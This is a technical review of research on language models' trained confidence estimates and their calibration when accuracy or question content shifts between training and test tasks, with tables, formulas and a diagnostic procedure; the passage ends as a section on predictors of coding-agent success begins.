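The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46. Random errors at the end of the scale are too small to explain the overconfidence on the hardest questions. With a true probability of 9.6 percent and random errors as large as Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, the average reported confidence would be about 12 percent, far below the observed 34.2 percent.

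Michael and colleagues measured the effect for each model as the slope of a regression of the signed gap on difficulty. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the probability of success with the best possible guess. The models' guesses were close to the best ones on average, so one extra point of difficulty cost roughly one point of accuracy. That gives the slope a simple meaning:

slope ≈ 1 − (points by which confidence falls for each extra point of difficulty)

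A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, so the signed gap between them is the same at every difficulty. A model with a slope of 0 can still be miscalibrated, for example if it is always 20 points overconfident. A slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty.

The average slope was 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the six chat models. When difficulty rose by 10 points, confidence fell by about 8 points in the reasoning models and by less than 3 in the chat models. The slopes also varied within each group. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, had one of 0.192.

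Some models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in 71.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses and in none of Claude Haiku 3's. When Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no such evidence, the average slopes hardly changed, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. But three of the five reasoning models then had fewer than 50 responses each, and the slope for one of them, o3, rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The two Claude reasoning models kept many more responses and had slopes of 0.177 and 0.264, still well below those of most chat models.

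LifeEval also makes difficulty unusually easy to see, because the margin is part of the question. The same two Claude models were 39 and 26 points overconfident on the logic puzzles, where nothing in the question indicates how hard it is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but below that level their judgments of difficulty were barely related to their success.

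Other signals of difficulty are also imperfect. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured a mathematics problem's difficulty as the share of other models that failed it. Difficulty had a correlation of about 0.55 with how often a model changed its answer when the problem was reworded, but only about 0.25 with the model's average uncertainty about the next token. A model that relies on such signals will adjust its confidence too little, as the length predictor did with its unreliable cue.

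### Blaming the fine-tuning set

Underconfidence on easy tasks after training on hard ones is weak evidence that the training set caused it, because a model whose confidence varies too little with difficulty would show the same pattern regardless of its training.

The accuracy at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence is more informative. Models without confidence training made this switch somewhere between 82 and 94 percent accuracy on the ordinary question sets. On LifeEval, a straight line between the hardest and easiest levels places the switch at about 66 percent. The GPT-3 numbers model tended to be underconfident on Multi-answer, where its accuracy was only 58 percent. On the logic puzzles, at about the same accuracy, models without confidence training were 25 points overconfident.

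The difference fits the idea that training on Add-subtract, which has a base rate of 26 percent, lowered GPT-3's confidence. But the comparison involves different models and different questions, and GPT-3's untrained answer logit was also underconfident on Multi-answer.

The training set and a weak response to difficulty can also jointly cause miscalibration. The training set may determine the accuracy at which mean confidence matches accuracy, while the slope determines how quickly the error grows as accuracy moves away from that point. If the numbers model's mean confidence matched its accuracy in training, its slope between Add-subtract and Multi-answer was at most 16.4 / 31.1, or 0.53. With a slope of 0, its mean confidence would still have matched its accuracy on the easier questions, despite the low base rate in training.

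## Later studies of trained confidence on unfamiliar tasks

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained newer models to give their confidence on some tasks and then tested them on others. Accuracy and content usually changed together between the training and test tasks, as they did for GPT-3. The most useful exceptions are one study that kept accuracy nearly constant and a few pairs of datasets in other studies that match in accuracy or content but not both.

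### New topics at similar accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained their ten models to predict their accuracy on each question before answering it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a generated set of arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets.

Each topic went entirely into either the training set or the test set. The researchers searched 10,000 random splits for one that put about 90 percent of the questions in training and kept accuracy similar in both sets. These are the averages over the ten models.

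| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 4 options | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, 10 options | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| MedMCQA, 4 options | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Arithmetic, 4 options | 46.2% | 42.5% |
| Arithmetic, 10 options | 23.4% | 21.9% |

The match is looser for some models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy on four-option arithmetic fell from 55.9 to 44.9 percent. But the base rate barely changed for most models, so errors on the test topics must come mainly from the change in content.

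The correlation of 0.73 between trained confidence and accuracy is an average over the datasets. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence was even more closely related to output consistency, a measure of how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities, −Σ p ln p. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly. Its consistency is 0.69 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.9 if that option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong. Confidence based on consistency therefore stays high when the model reliably makes the same error.

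Qwen3.5-9B made this mistake on the held-out medical topics, where its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was much too high on many questions where accuracy was close to zero, and it never fell below 25 percent, the accuracy of a random guess. On held-out arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

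Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and training included both harder multiplication and easy addition. The training data had nothing as close to ophthalmology or philosophy. When the researchers tested every model on all five datasets, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic and consistency elsewhere, while the confidence of those trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA followed consistency on every dataset. For individual questions, the shift from accuracy towards consistency correlated at 0.49 with distance from the nearest training questions. The correlation fell to 0.07 when the researchers probed the middle of the network instead of the end, because confidence then followed consistency at almost any distance.

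Content shift can therefore look like an accuracy shift. If a new topic has more questions the model consistently gets wrong than the training topics did, accuracy falls while confidence stays high. Lowering all the confidences would correct the average but would not show which answers are wrong.

Accuracy also varied widely in the tests across datasets, with mean test accuracy ranging from 22 to 54 percent. Yax and colleagues do not report calibration error, AUROC or signed gap for these tests. The correlation they report would be the same if every confidence were 20 points too low, so it cannot show how the change in accuracy affected calibration.

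### From retrieval to reasoning

*Confidence is Not Universal*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), divides tasks into two families, one centred on reasoning and the other on retrieving or copying information. Confidence training transferred between tasks within each family. Training on retrieval did not transfer to reasoning, and training across the two families worsened both calibration and accuracy.

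The abstract gives no accuracies or calibration errors, so it is unclear whether the families also differed in base rate. The training also made answers worse, which creates an accuracy shift of its own. Transfer between families recovered when the model learned separate confidences in its reasoning and in having found the right evidence. This favours content as the explanation, because a difference in base rate alone gives no obvious reason for separate confidences to help.

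*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found a similar divide. It tested an external classifier on features of the reasoning that models wrote while judging their confidence. The classifier transferred between two mathematics benchmarks with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but did no better than chance between computation and factual recall. Between two recall benchmarks, it transferred well in only one direction, with an AUROC of 0.67 from SQuAD to LegalBench and 0.51 in reverse.

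Probes on a model's activations seem to transfer more widely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks to distinguish states that led to recovery from those that led to failure. In 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, a probe trained on one task beat chance on the other. The AUROCs were modest, though. For Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between types, and were only 0.55 to 0.60 from arithmetic to other types.

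In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) selected questions from nine datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 percent of any subset, which limited differences in base rate to 30 percentage points. He trained one probe on the model's activations after it had answered, and a second to predict the first probe's output from activations before the answer. The second probe transferred between datasets in the same domain, such as two sets of factual questions.

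Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, found a much more severe failure in routers, which decide whether a cheap model can handle a question or should pass it to an expensive one. Nguyen trained logistic regressions on embeddings of about 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions to predict whether a small model would answer correctly, then tested them on TriviaQA. Nguyen compared them with the average log-probability of the tokens in the small model's answer, which needs no training.

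| | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the three small models | 31–44% | 55–72% |
| Router, mean AUROC | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Token log-probability, mean AUROC | 0.681 | 0.782 |

AUROC would not change under strict label shift, so the higher base rate alone cannot explain why the router's AUROC fell almost to chance. Nguyen argues that the router learned which regions of the embedding space held easy exam questions, and that trivia questions lie elsewhere. A router trained on one model's results also worked on the other two models, with AUROCs of 0.663 to 0.675, although their accuracies on the same questions were 7 and 13 points lower. The router could therefore still rank questions when only accuracy changed, but barely could when the content changed as well. Nguyen does not report calibration error, so the level of confidence may have been wrong in both cases.

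### Training on one dataset with a Brier loss

Li and colleagues do report both calibration error and accuracy for ConfTuner. Their method trains the model's written confidence on outcomes, with a loss that averages the squared error over every number the model might write:

loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

where q_i is the probability of writing "i percent" and y is the correctness label. Suppose an answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.502. Writing "20" every time would reduce it to 0.04. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest its true chance of being right.

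They trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. Besides TriviaQA, they tested the models on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), StrategyQA (questions that need unstated reasoning steps) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test set | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (as in training) | 33.2% | 0.041 | 0.738 |
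| TruthfulQA | 37.0% | 0.196 | 0.574 |
| StrategyQA | 66.8% | 0.139 | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | 72.0% | 0.039 | 0.682 |
| GSM8K | 78.5% | 0.128 | 0.701 |

Accuracy was 39 points higher on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA, yet calibration was just as good. Given the calibration errors, mean confidence was at most 37 percent on HotpotQA and at least 68 percent on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA was closest to HotpotQA in accuracy and had the largest calibration error. Models often repeat common misconceptions consistently, and confidence based on consistency would miss such errors.

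The results for Ministral-8B are less striking. Its calibration error rose from 0.103 on HotpotQA to 0.174 on TriviaQA, but was again highest on TruthfulQA, at 0.272. Qwen2.5-7B still had an error of 0.421 on HotpotQA itself after training, so its results on other datasets are weak evidence about transfer.

Li and colleagues also trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA. The untrained model's accuracy was 80 percent on GSM8K and 36 percent on HotpotQA.

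| Test set | Untrained accuracy | Calibration error, trained on HotpotQA | Calibration error, trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 0.041 | 0.231 |
| TruthfulQA | 37% | 0.196 | 0.226 |
| StrategyQA | 71% | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA | 74% | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| GSM8K | 80% | 0.128 | 0.075 |

HotpotQA was a much better training set for TriviaQA than GSM8K was, even though TriviaQA is closer to GSM8K in accuracy. TriviaQA is closer to HotpotQA in content, since both ask about general knowledge. GSM8K was the better training set for StrategyQA, but the two are similar both in accuracy and in requiring several steps of reasoning. The rise to 0.231 on HotpotQA is consistent with an accuracy shift, from about 80 percent in training to about 36 percent in testing, but the content changed just as much. The paper's tables do not show whether any of these errors reflect overconfidence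 or underconfidence.

Confidence may have adjusted so well to TriviaQA because the model wrote its answer first. When Llama instead wrote its confidence before its answer, the error rose from 0.041 to 0.069 on HotpotQA but from 0.039 to 0.149 on TriviaQA. The written answer apparently provided evidence of difficulty that carried over to new questions, much as token log-probability did in Nguyen's test. On GSM8K, however, the error was lower when confidence came first.

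### Supervised tuning on selected hard questions

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B with supervised fine-tuning. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most frequent one. The target confidence was the model's accuracy at that level of agreement, plus a little noise. For example, if the model was right 35 percent of the time when eight of ten answers agreed, the target for such questions was between 30 and 40 percent.

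Too many questions had perfect agreement, so the researchers discarded some of them to spread the targets more evenly. This lowered the accuracy of the training data. For GPT-4.1-mini, it fell from 54 to 31 percent on MMLU-Pro, from 46 to 23 percent on GSM8K and from 84 to 56 percent on TriviaQA. As a result, accuracy on the training data differed from accuracy on ordinary test sets.

In twelve comparisons, a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. Each change below is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the test set minus the accuracy of the most frequent answers in the training dataset, in percentage points. All these test sets went through the same selection.

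| Tested on | Trained on | GPT-4.1-mini: change | GPT-4.1-mini: calibration error | Llama: change | Llama: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | +3 | 0.08 | +7 | 0.20 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | −30 | 0.20 | −32 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | −12 | 0.16 | −18 | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | −50 | 0.38 | −45 | 0.51 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | +18 | 0.04 | +22 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | +28 | 0.10 | +31 | 0.19 |

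For each test set and each model, the training set with the smaller change in accuracy gave the lower calibration error, as an accuracy-shift account predicts. Falls in accuracy also increased calibration error more than rises of the same size. Both models were overconfident before training, and any remaining overconfidence would add to the effect of a fall and offset the effect of a rise.

Six matches out of six is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were trained and tested on the same three datasets. The better training set was also often closer in content to the test set. MMLU-Pro includes mathematics, so it is closer to GSM8K than TriviaQA is, and it tests knowledge, so it is closer to TriviaQA than GSM8K is. Discrimination was also mediocre in most pairs, with AUROC at 0.71 or more when the test set was TriviaQA but between 0.55 and 0.65 otherwise.

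Steyvers and colleagues show the direction of error only in diagrams. When accuracy is very low, however, it follows from the calibration error. Call the overconfident part of the error O and the underconfident part U. Calibration error is O + U, and the signed gap is O − U. Confidence in a bin can fall short of accuracy by no more than the accuracy itself, so U cannot exceed the overall accuracy a. Hence

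signed gap ≥ calibration error − 2a

Training on TriviaQA lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 21 percent to 6 percent, and its calibration error after training was 0.38. These figures imply that its mean confidence was between 32 and 44 percent, which was at least 26 points above its accuracy but well below the 56 percent average of the training targets. The training contributed to this overconfidence by making the answers worse.

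The researchers also trained on all three datasets together and tested on three new ones. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy averaged about 32 percent on the combined training data.

| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini: accuracy | GPT-4.1-mini: error before → after | Llama: accuracy | Llama: error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 82% | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 |
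| LegalBench (law) | 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 52% | 0.34 → 0.08 |

A constant confidence of 32 percent would have given GPT-4.1-mini errors of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.30, so its confidence rose substantially on all three test sets. Calibration got worse only on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was highest, although the increases in error were not statistically significant. This version of TruthfulQA had two answer options, which partly explains why accuracy was much higher than in Li and colleagues' tests. Training that lowers confidence everywhere would produce this pattern, because it would reduce overconfidence on harder tests and cause underconfidence on an easy one.

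The training task also mattered. Steyvers and colleagues added an exercise in which the model saw pairs of the same training questions and chose the one it was more likely to get right. GPT-4.1-mini's errors on the new datasets fell to 0.13, 0.15 and 0.15, and Llama's fell to 0.05 on MetaMedQA and 0.03 on LegalBench. Since the training questions had not changed, a smaller accuracy gap cannot explain most of this improvement.

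### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Damani and colleagues developed RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. They report that it improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR also outperformed the supervised alternative they tried, a separate classifier trained to score finished answers.

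In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) compared RLCR with their own method under the same conditions. A model trained with CALIBER gives its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first confidence is the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer was right. Each confidence earns a reward of 1 minus its squared error, on top of the reward for a right answer.

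They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems, each of which an 8-billion-parameter model had solved at most 70 percent of the time. Such problems were still not hard for the two trained models, which got roughly 80 percent of held-out problems right. The unfamiliar test sets were all harder: TriviaQA, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). These results are for the smaller model and use its confidence after answering. The other two methods had almost the same accuracies as CALIBER.

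| Test set | Accuracy | CALIBER: error | CALIBER: AUROC | RLCR: error | RLCR: AUROC | No confidence reward: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.211 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.161 | 0.814 | 0.317 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.149 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.655 | 0.789 |

CALIBER's error grew with each drop in accuracy. The reported errors on mathematics are slightly too low, because Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics test set to choose which checkpoint to report.

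On SimpleQA, the bound for low accuracy gives overconfidence of at least 20 points for CALIBER and 45 points for RLCR. CALIBER's mean confidence was between 25 and 35 percent, compared with roughly 78 percent on mathematics, a fall of about 40 to 55 points while accuracy fell by 73. Its confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, so it reflected some of the difficulty but did not fall enough. Training at a high base rate would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that made confidence respond too weakly to difficulty. Moving from mathematics to factual questions also changes the content as well as the base rate.

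The larger model is a better test because its accuracy was almost the same on two of the unfamiliar datasets. With CALIBER it got 58 percent right on GPQA and 57 percent on TriviaQA, both about 24 points below its accuracy on mathematics. The calibration errors were 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA, a fourfold difference that a change in base rate cannot explain. GPQA requires reasoning more like that in mathematics, which suggests that the content of the questions made the difference. Yet AUROC was higher on TriviaQA (0.857 against 0.731), so the problem there was the level of confidence rather than the ranking of answers.

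Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, training the first confidence on the single outcome and the second on the average over attempts. For the smaller model, calibration error fell slightly on mathematics, to 0.024, but rose from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Both versions were trained on the same problems, and their accuracies on SimpleQA were within half a point of each other. As in the two-family example, calibration on familiar questions did not show which predictor would fail.

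A simplified version of another method, CoCA, is nearly a pure case of accuracy shift. The model states its confidence only before reasoning, and training fits that confidence to the model's average accuracy over attempts. For the larger model, the published scores almost exactly match those of a predictor that always outputs 0.805.

| Test set | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error of a constant 0.805 | Brier score | Brier score of a constant 0.805 |
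|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Its calibration error on mathematics was among the lowest of all the methods, but its AUROC of 0.508 means that its confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones barely better than chance. Finlay and colleagues describe how such a collapse can happen. Every attempt at a problem has the same target, so if the model writes similar confidences each time, the rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. To prevent this, they trained CALIBER's first confidence on its own for 100 to 400 steps before adding the other rewards.

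### Accuracy shift or content shift

The tests fall into three groups, depending on whether accuracy, content or both could explain the errors.

| Result | Best reading | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified CoCA, 30 billion parameters | Accuracy shift | Confidence was nearly constant, so it could not respond to anything |
| Steyvers and colleagues' twelve pairs | Fits accuracy shift | Datasets closer in accuracy were often closer in content |
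| Yax and colleagues' matched splits | Content shift | Correlations do not show how far off the confidence was |
| Nguyen's router on TriviaQA | Content shift | A new mix of questions can also change AUROC |
| ConfTuner on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA | Content shift | The pattern was weaker in the other two models |
| CALIBER on GPQA and TriviaQA, 30 billion parameters | Content shift | GPQA supplied only 198 questions |
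| CALIBER and RLCR on SimpleQA | Cannot tell | Accuracy and content both changed greatly |
| Retrieval to reasoning, in *Confidence is Not Universal* | Cannot tell | The two families may also differ in accuracy |

The content-shift results do not rule out an effect of accuracy in the same models. ConfTuner's confidence adjusted to a 39-point rise in accuracy on TriviaQA, but this evidence covers only one model and two sets of general-knowledge questions. The training base rate could still have affected confidence where the new questions also lacked familiar signs of difficulty.

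## How to test whether the accuracy shift is the cause

Accuracy and content changed together in most of these studies, so it is hard to say which of them caused the miscalibration. A researcher who has the fine-tuned model and labelled answers from both sets of tasks can narrow down the cause in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the accuracies of the task families in the two datasets.
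2. Measure the signed gap in each family.
3. Correct the test confidences with more and more flexible formulas, and see how much error each one removes.
4. Reweight the test answers so that they have the training accuracy.
5. Retrain the model on sets that differ only in their accuracy distribution.

Steps 1 to 4 can rule out explanations. Only retraining changes the accuracy distribution while holding everything else fixed.

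The researcher should first test the model on new questions from the training tasks. If its confidence is already wrong there, a shift need not be the cause. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) report in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* that training GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K cut its calibration error on new GSM8K questions from 0.75 to 0.04. The change of task therefore contributed to its larger errors of 0.08 on MMLU-Pro and 0.10 on TriviaQA.

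### Family accuracies

A histogram of family accuracies for each dataset shows whether there is an accuracy shift. If the histograms look alike, label-distribution shift cannot explain the miscalibration, and content shift is the most likely cause. If they differ, the shift may still be harmless, because a predictor whose confidence tracks difficulty stays calibrated. The histograms also show which test accuracies were rare among the training targets.

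Confidence training can change a model's answers, so the test accuracies should come from the fine-tuned model. Each family also needs enough questions to estimate its accuracy well. With 100 questions, as in the GPT-3 experiment, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points. With 20 questions, the standard error is 11 points, and the histogram will look more spread out than the true accuracies are.

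Developers can do this check before training. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a confidence predictor for models that answer most questions on popular benchmarks correctly. Those benchmarks provide few wrong answers to learn from, so the developers prioritized benchmarks on which strong models score between 20 and 80 percent. They considered MMLU too easy (over 85 percent) and FrontierMath too hard (under 5 percent). This gave a better balance of right and wrong answers, but anyone who uses the predictor on a benchmark as easy as MMLU should expect an accuracy shift.

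### Signed gaps by family

The constant baseline, which always predicts the training base rate q, has a signed gap of q − a on a family with accuracy a, so it becomes more underconfident as families get easier. A predictor pulled only partway toward the training base rate will show a weaker version of this pattern.

Suppose the training base rate was 0.26 and the test set contains four equally common families. Predictors P and Q are both underconfident by 0.12 overall.

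| Family | Accuracy | Gap: always 0.26 | Gap: predictor P | Gap: predictor Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.54 | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

P's gap is half the constant baseline's gap in every family and changes sign at the training base rate, as expected from an accuracy shift. Q's error comes almost entirely from Family 3. High accuracy cannot be the reason, because Q is well calibrated on the easier Family 4. The researcher should look for something unusual in the content of Family 3.

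Models without confidence training also become less overconfident as tasks get easier, so P's pattern does not prove an accuracy shift. However, those models' gaps changed sign at much higher accuracies than P's did.

If the same families appear in both datasets, the training data can predict the test gap. The researcher measures each family's gap on held-out training questions, then averages the gaps using the families' shares of the test set. The length predictor from the two-family example was perfectly calibrated in training as a whole, but its mean confidence was 0.058 too high on family A and 0.524 too low on family B. The test set was 20 percent A and 80 percent B, so the predicted gap is

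0.2 × 0.058 − 0.8 × 0.524 = −0.41

which is exactly the gap it had. A match like this means that the change in mix accounts for the average error. In the calculator example, the family predictor had no gap on either family in training, so the prediction is 0, but the actual gap was −0.49. The mismatch reveals that the model's chance of success on the questions themselves had changed.

The researcher can estimate each family's accuracy from one half of its questions and its signed gap from the other half, so that chance doesn't produce a false slope in these comparisons.

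### Corrections with increasing freedom

The next step is to correct the test confidences and see how flexible the correction has to be. Let x be the original confidence in log-odds.

| Correction | New log-odds | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | x + log-odds(π_test) − log-odds(π_train) | A strict label shift |
| Fitted intercept | x + b | Any constant shift in log-odds |
| Platt scaling | ax + b | A constant shift, and confidence that is too extreme or too timid |
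| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing function of x | Any error that leaves the ranking of answers intact |

Prior correction needs only the two base rates. The other corrections need labelled test answers, some to fit the correction and some to measure the remaining error. The usual way to fit b, or a and b, is to minimise the log score. Fitting the intercept this way makes mean confidence equal to accuracy on the fitting data.

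Isotonic regression starts by sorting the answers by confidence. Suppose five answers in ascending order have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second answer was right but the third, which had higher confidence, was wrong, so the method merges them and gives both a confidence of 0.5. The corrected confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few answers, isotonic regression mostly fits noise, so it needs more labels than the other corrections.

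Temperature scaling, another common method, divides the log-odds by a fitted number T, but it is a poor test for an accuracy shift. A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so dividing leaves it unchanged, and no temperature can raise a confidence of 0.3 above 0.5. If a model gives low confidence to answers that are mostly right, the correction must also add an intercept to the log-odds.

The simplest correction that works gives a clue to the cause:

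- If prior correction removes the error, the data fit a strict label shift.
- If only a fitted intercept works, the error is still a constant shift, but the base rates do not give its size.
- If the slope a matters, confidence responds too weakly or too strongly to difficulty.
- If only isotonic regression works, the error varies along the scale, as it does when confidence has a ceiling.
- If none of them helps much, the model has probably lost the ability to rank its answers.

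The size of the fitted intercept b also indicates how far confidence adjusted to the change in accuracy. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 26 percent on Add-subtract to 58 percent on Multi-answer, a change of 1.37 in log-odds. A b near 1.37 would mean that confidence had not adjusted to the easier questions, and a b near 0 would mean that it had adjusted fully. A negative b would mean overconfidence on the easier questions, which the rise in accuracy cannot explain. Even a b of exactly 1.37 would not prove that the accuracy shift was the cause, because unfamiliar content could lower confidence by the same amount.

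AUROC helps identify the last case in the list. Adding an intercept or scaling by a positive slope leaves AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties. If AUROC is much lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks, none of these corrections will restore it.

AUROC over a whole dataset can also change because the mix of easy and hard questions changed, so it is worth computing among questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for a method that estimates confidence from records of past attempts, measuring each question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. The method's AUROC advantage over the model's stated confidence was 0.08 on all questions and 0.05 with difficulty held constant, so more than half of the advantage did not come from recognising hard questions.

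### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score of a test set combines calibration, ranking and the difficulty of the questions. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, separate these with a decomposition known as CORP:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is a(1 − a), the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the test accuracy a. To find the other two terms, the researcher recalibrates the confidences by isotonic regression on the test answers. Miscalibration is how much the recalibrated confidences improve the Brier score over the original confidences, and discrimination is how much they improve it over the constant.

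These are the values for the length predictor.

| | Training | Test | Test after prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.169 | 0.006 |
| Discrimination | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Uncertainty | 0.141 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Brier score | 0.134 | 0.372 | 0.210 |

Most of the rise in the Brier score comes from miscalibration, but 0.083 of it comes from the uncertainty term, which rose because accuracy moved closer to one half. Prior correction removes nearly all the miscalibration, but the Brier score stays well above its training value. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that the correction had only partly worked.

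The discrimination term cannot exceed the uncertainty, so its values on two datasets are hard to compare. Öhman and Koufakou avoid this problem by comparing two predictors on the same test set, one that came from other data and one they trained on the target data. Uncertainty is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. The equivalent for language models would be to train a second confidence predictor on the test tasks and hold out separate questions for evaluation.

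### Emotion classifiers

Öhman and Koufakou used the decomposition and several of the corrections above to study classifiers that judge whether a text expresses an emotion. The mathematics is the same when the label is "fear" or "joy" instead of "correct". They trained a classifier on each of three human-labelled collections of English text, GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts), and applied it to the other two. This gave 30 transfers for the five emotions that all three collections share.

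The classifiers could disagree greatly about the level of an emotion while agreeing about the ranking. One version had a shared network with a separate output for each collection. Its BRIGHTER output marked 70.8 percent of 2,765 texts as fearful and its GoEmotions output marked 7.6 percent of the same texts, but the rank correlation between the two was 0.90.

The next table shows the average excess Brier score, which measures how much worse the transferred classifier did than one trained on the target collection. Both classifiers received the same kind of correction.

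| Correction | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
| Prior correction, from label frequencies in the two training sets | 0.055 |
| Prior correction, with the new frequency estimated from unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
| Fitted intercept | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.023 |

Base rates accounted for about half of the error. Fitting an intercept removed 72 percent of the error, and fitting the slope as well removed almost no more. Estimating the new base rate without labels, using the method of Saerens and colleagues, slightly increased the average error.

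Before correction, 0.088 of the excess was miscalibration and 0.024 was lost discrimination. The loss of 0.024 was large relative to the discrimination that classifiers trained on the target data achieved, at 55 percent of it. It was also close to the 0.023 that remained after isotonic regression, which is consistent with that correction removing nearly all the miscalibration.

The results behind this average vary widely between pairs of collections. For classifiers trained on BRIGHTER and tested on GoEmotions, an intercept cut the excess from 0.172 to 0.008. For those trained on XED and tested on BRIGHTER, it cut the excess only from 0.191 to 0.081, and isotonic regression still left 0.047. Part of the difficulty was that XED and BRIGHTER seem to label "surprise" differently. On BRIGHTER texts, a classifier trained on BRIGHTER had an AUROC of 0.884 for surprise, compared with 0.659 for one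 trained on XED. The equivalent for language models would be signs of difficulty that have a different meaning on the new tasks.

The collections differ in their texts, their labelling rules and how common each emotion is. As Öhman and Koufakou point out, the success of an intercept is therefore consistent with a base-rate effect but does not establish one.

### Predictors of coding agents' success

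Coding agents are AI systems that work on software problems over many steps. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied a predictor that reads the start of an agent's run and estimates whether the run will succeed, so that researchers can stop it early and save money. The predictor has one output for success and one for failure, and it predicts an outcome when either reaches 0.95. Cao trained it on nine agents and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten agents had been the test case. All ten agents worked on the same 500 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

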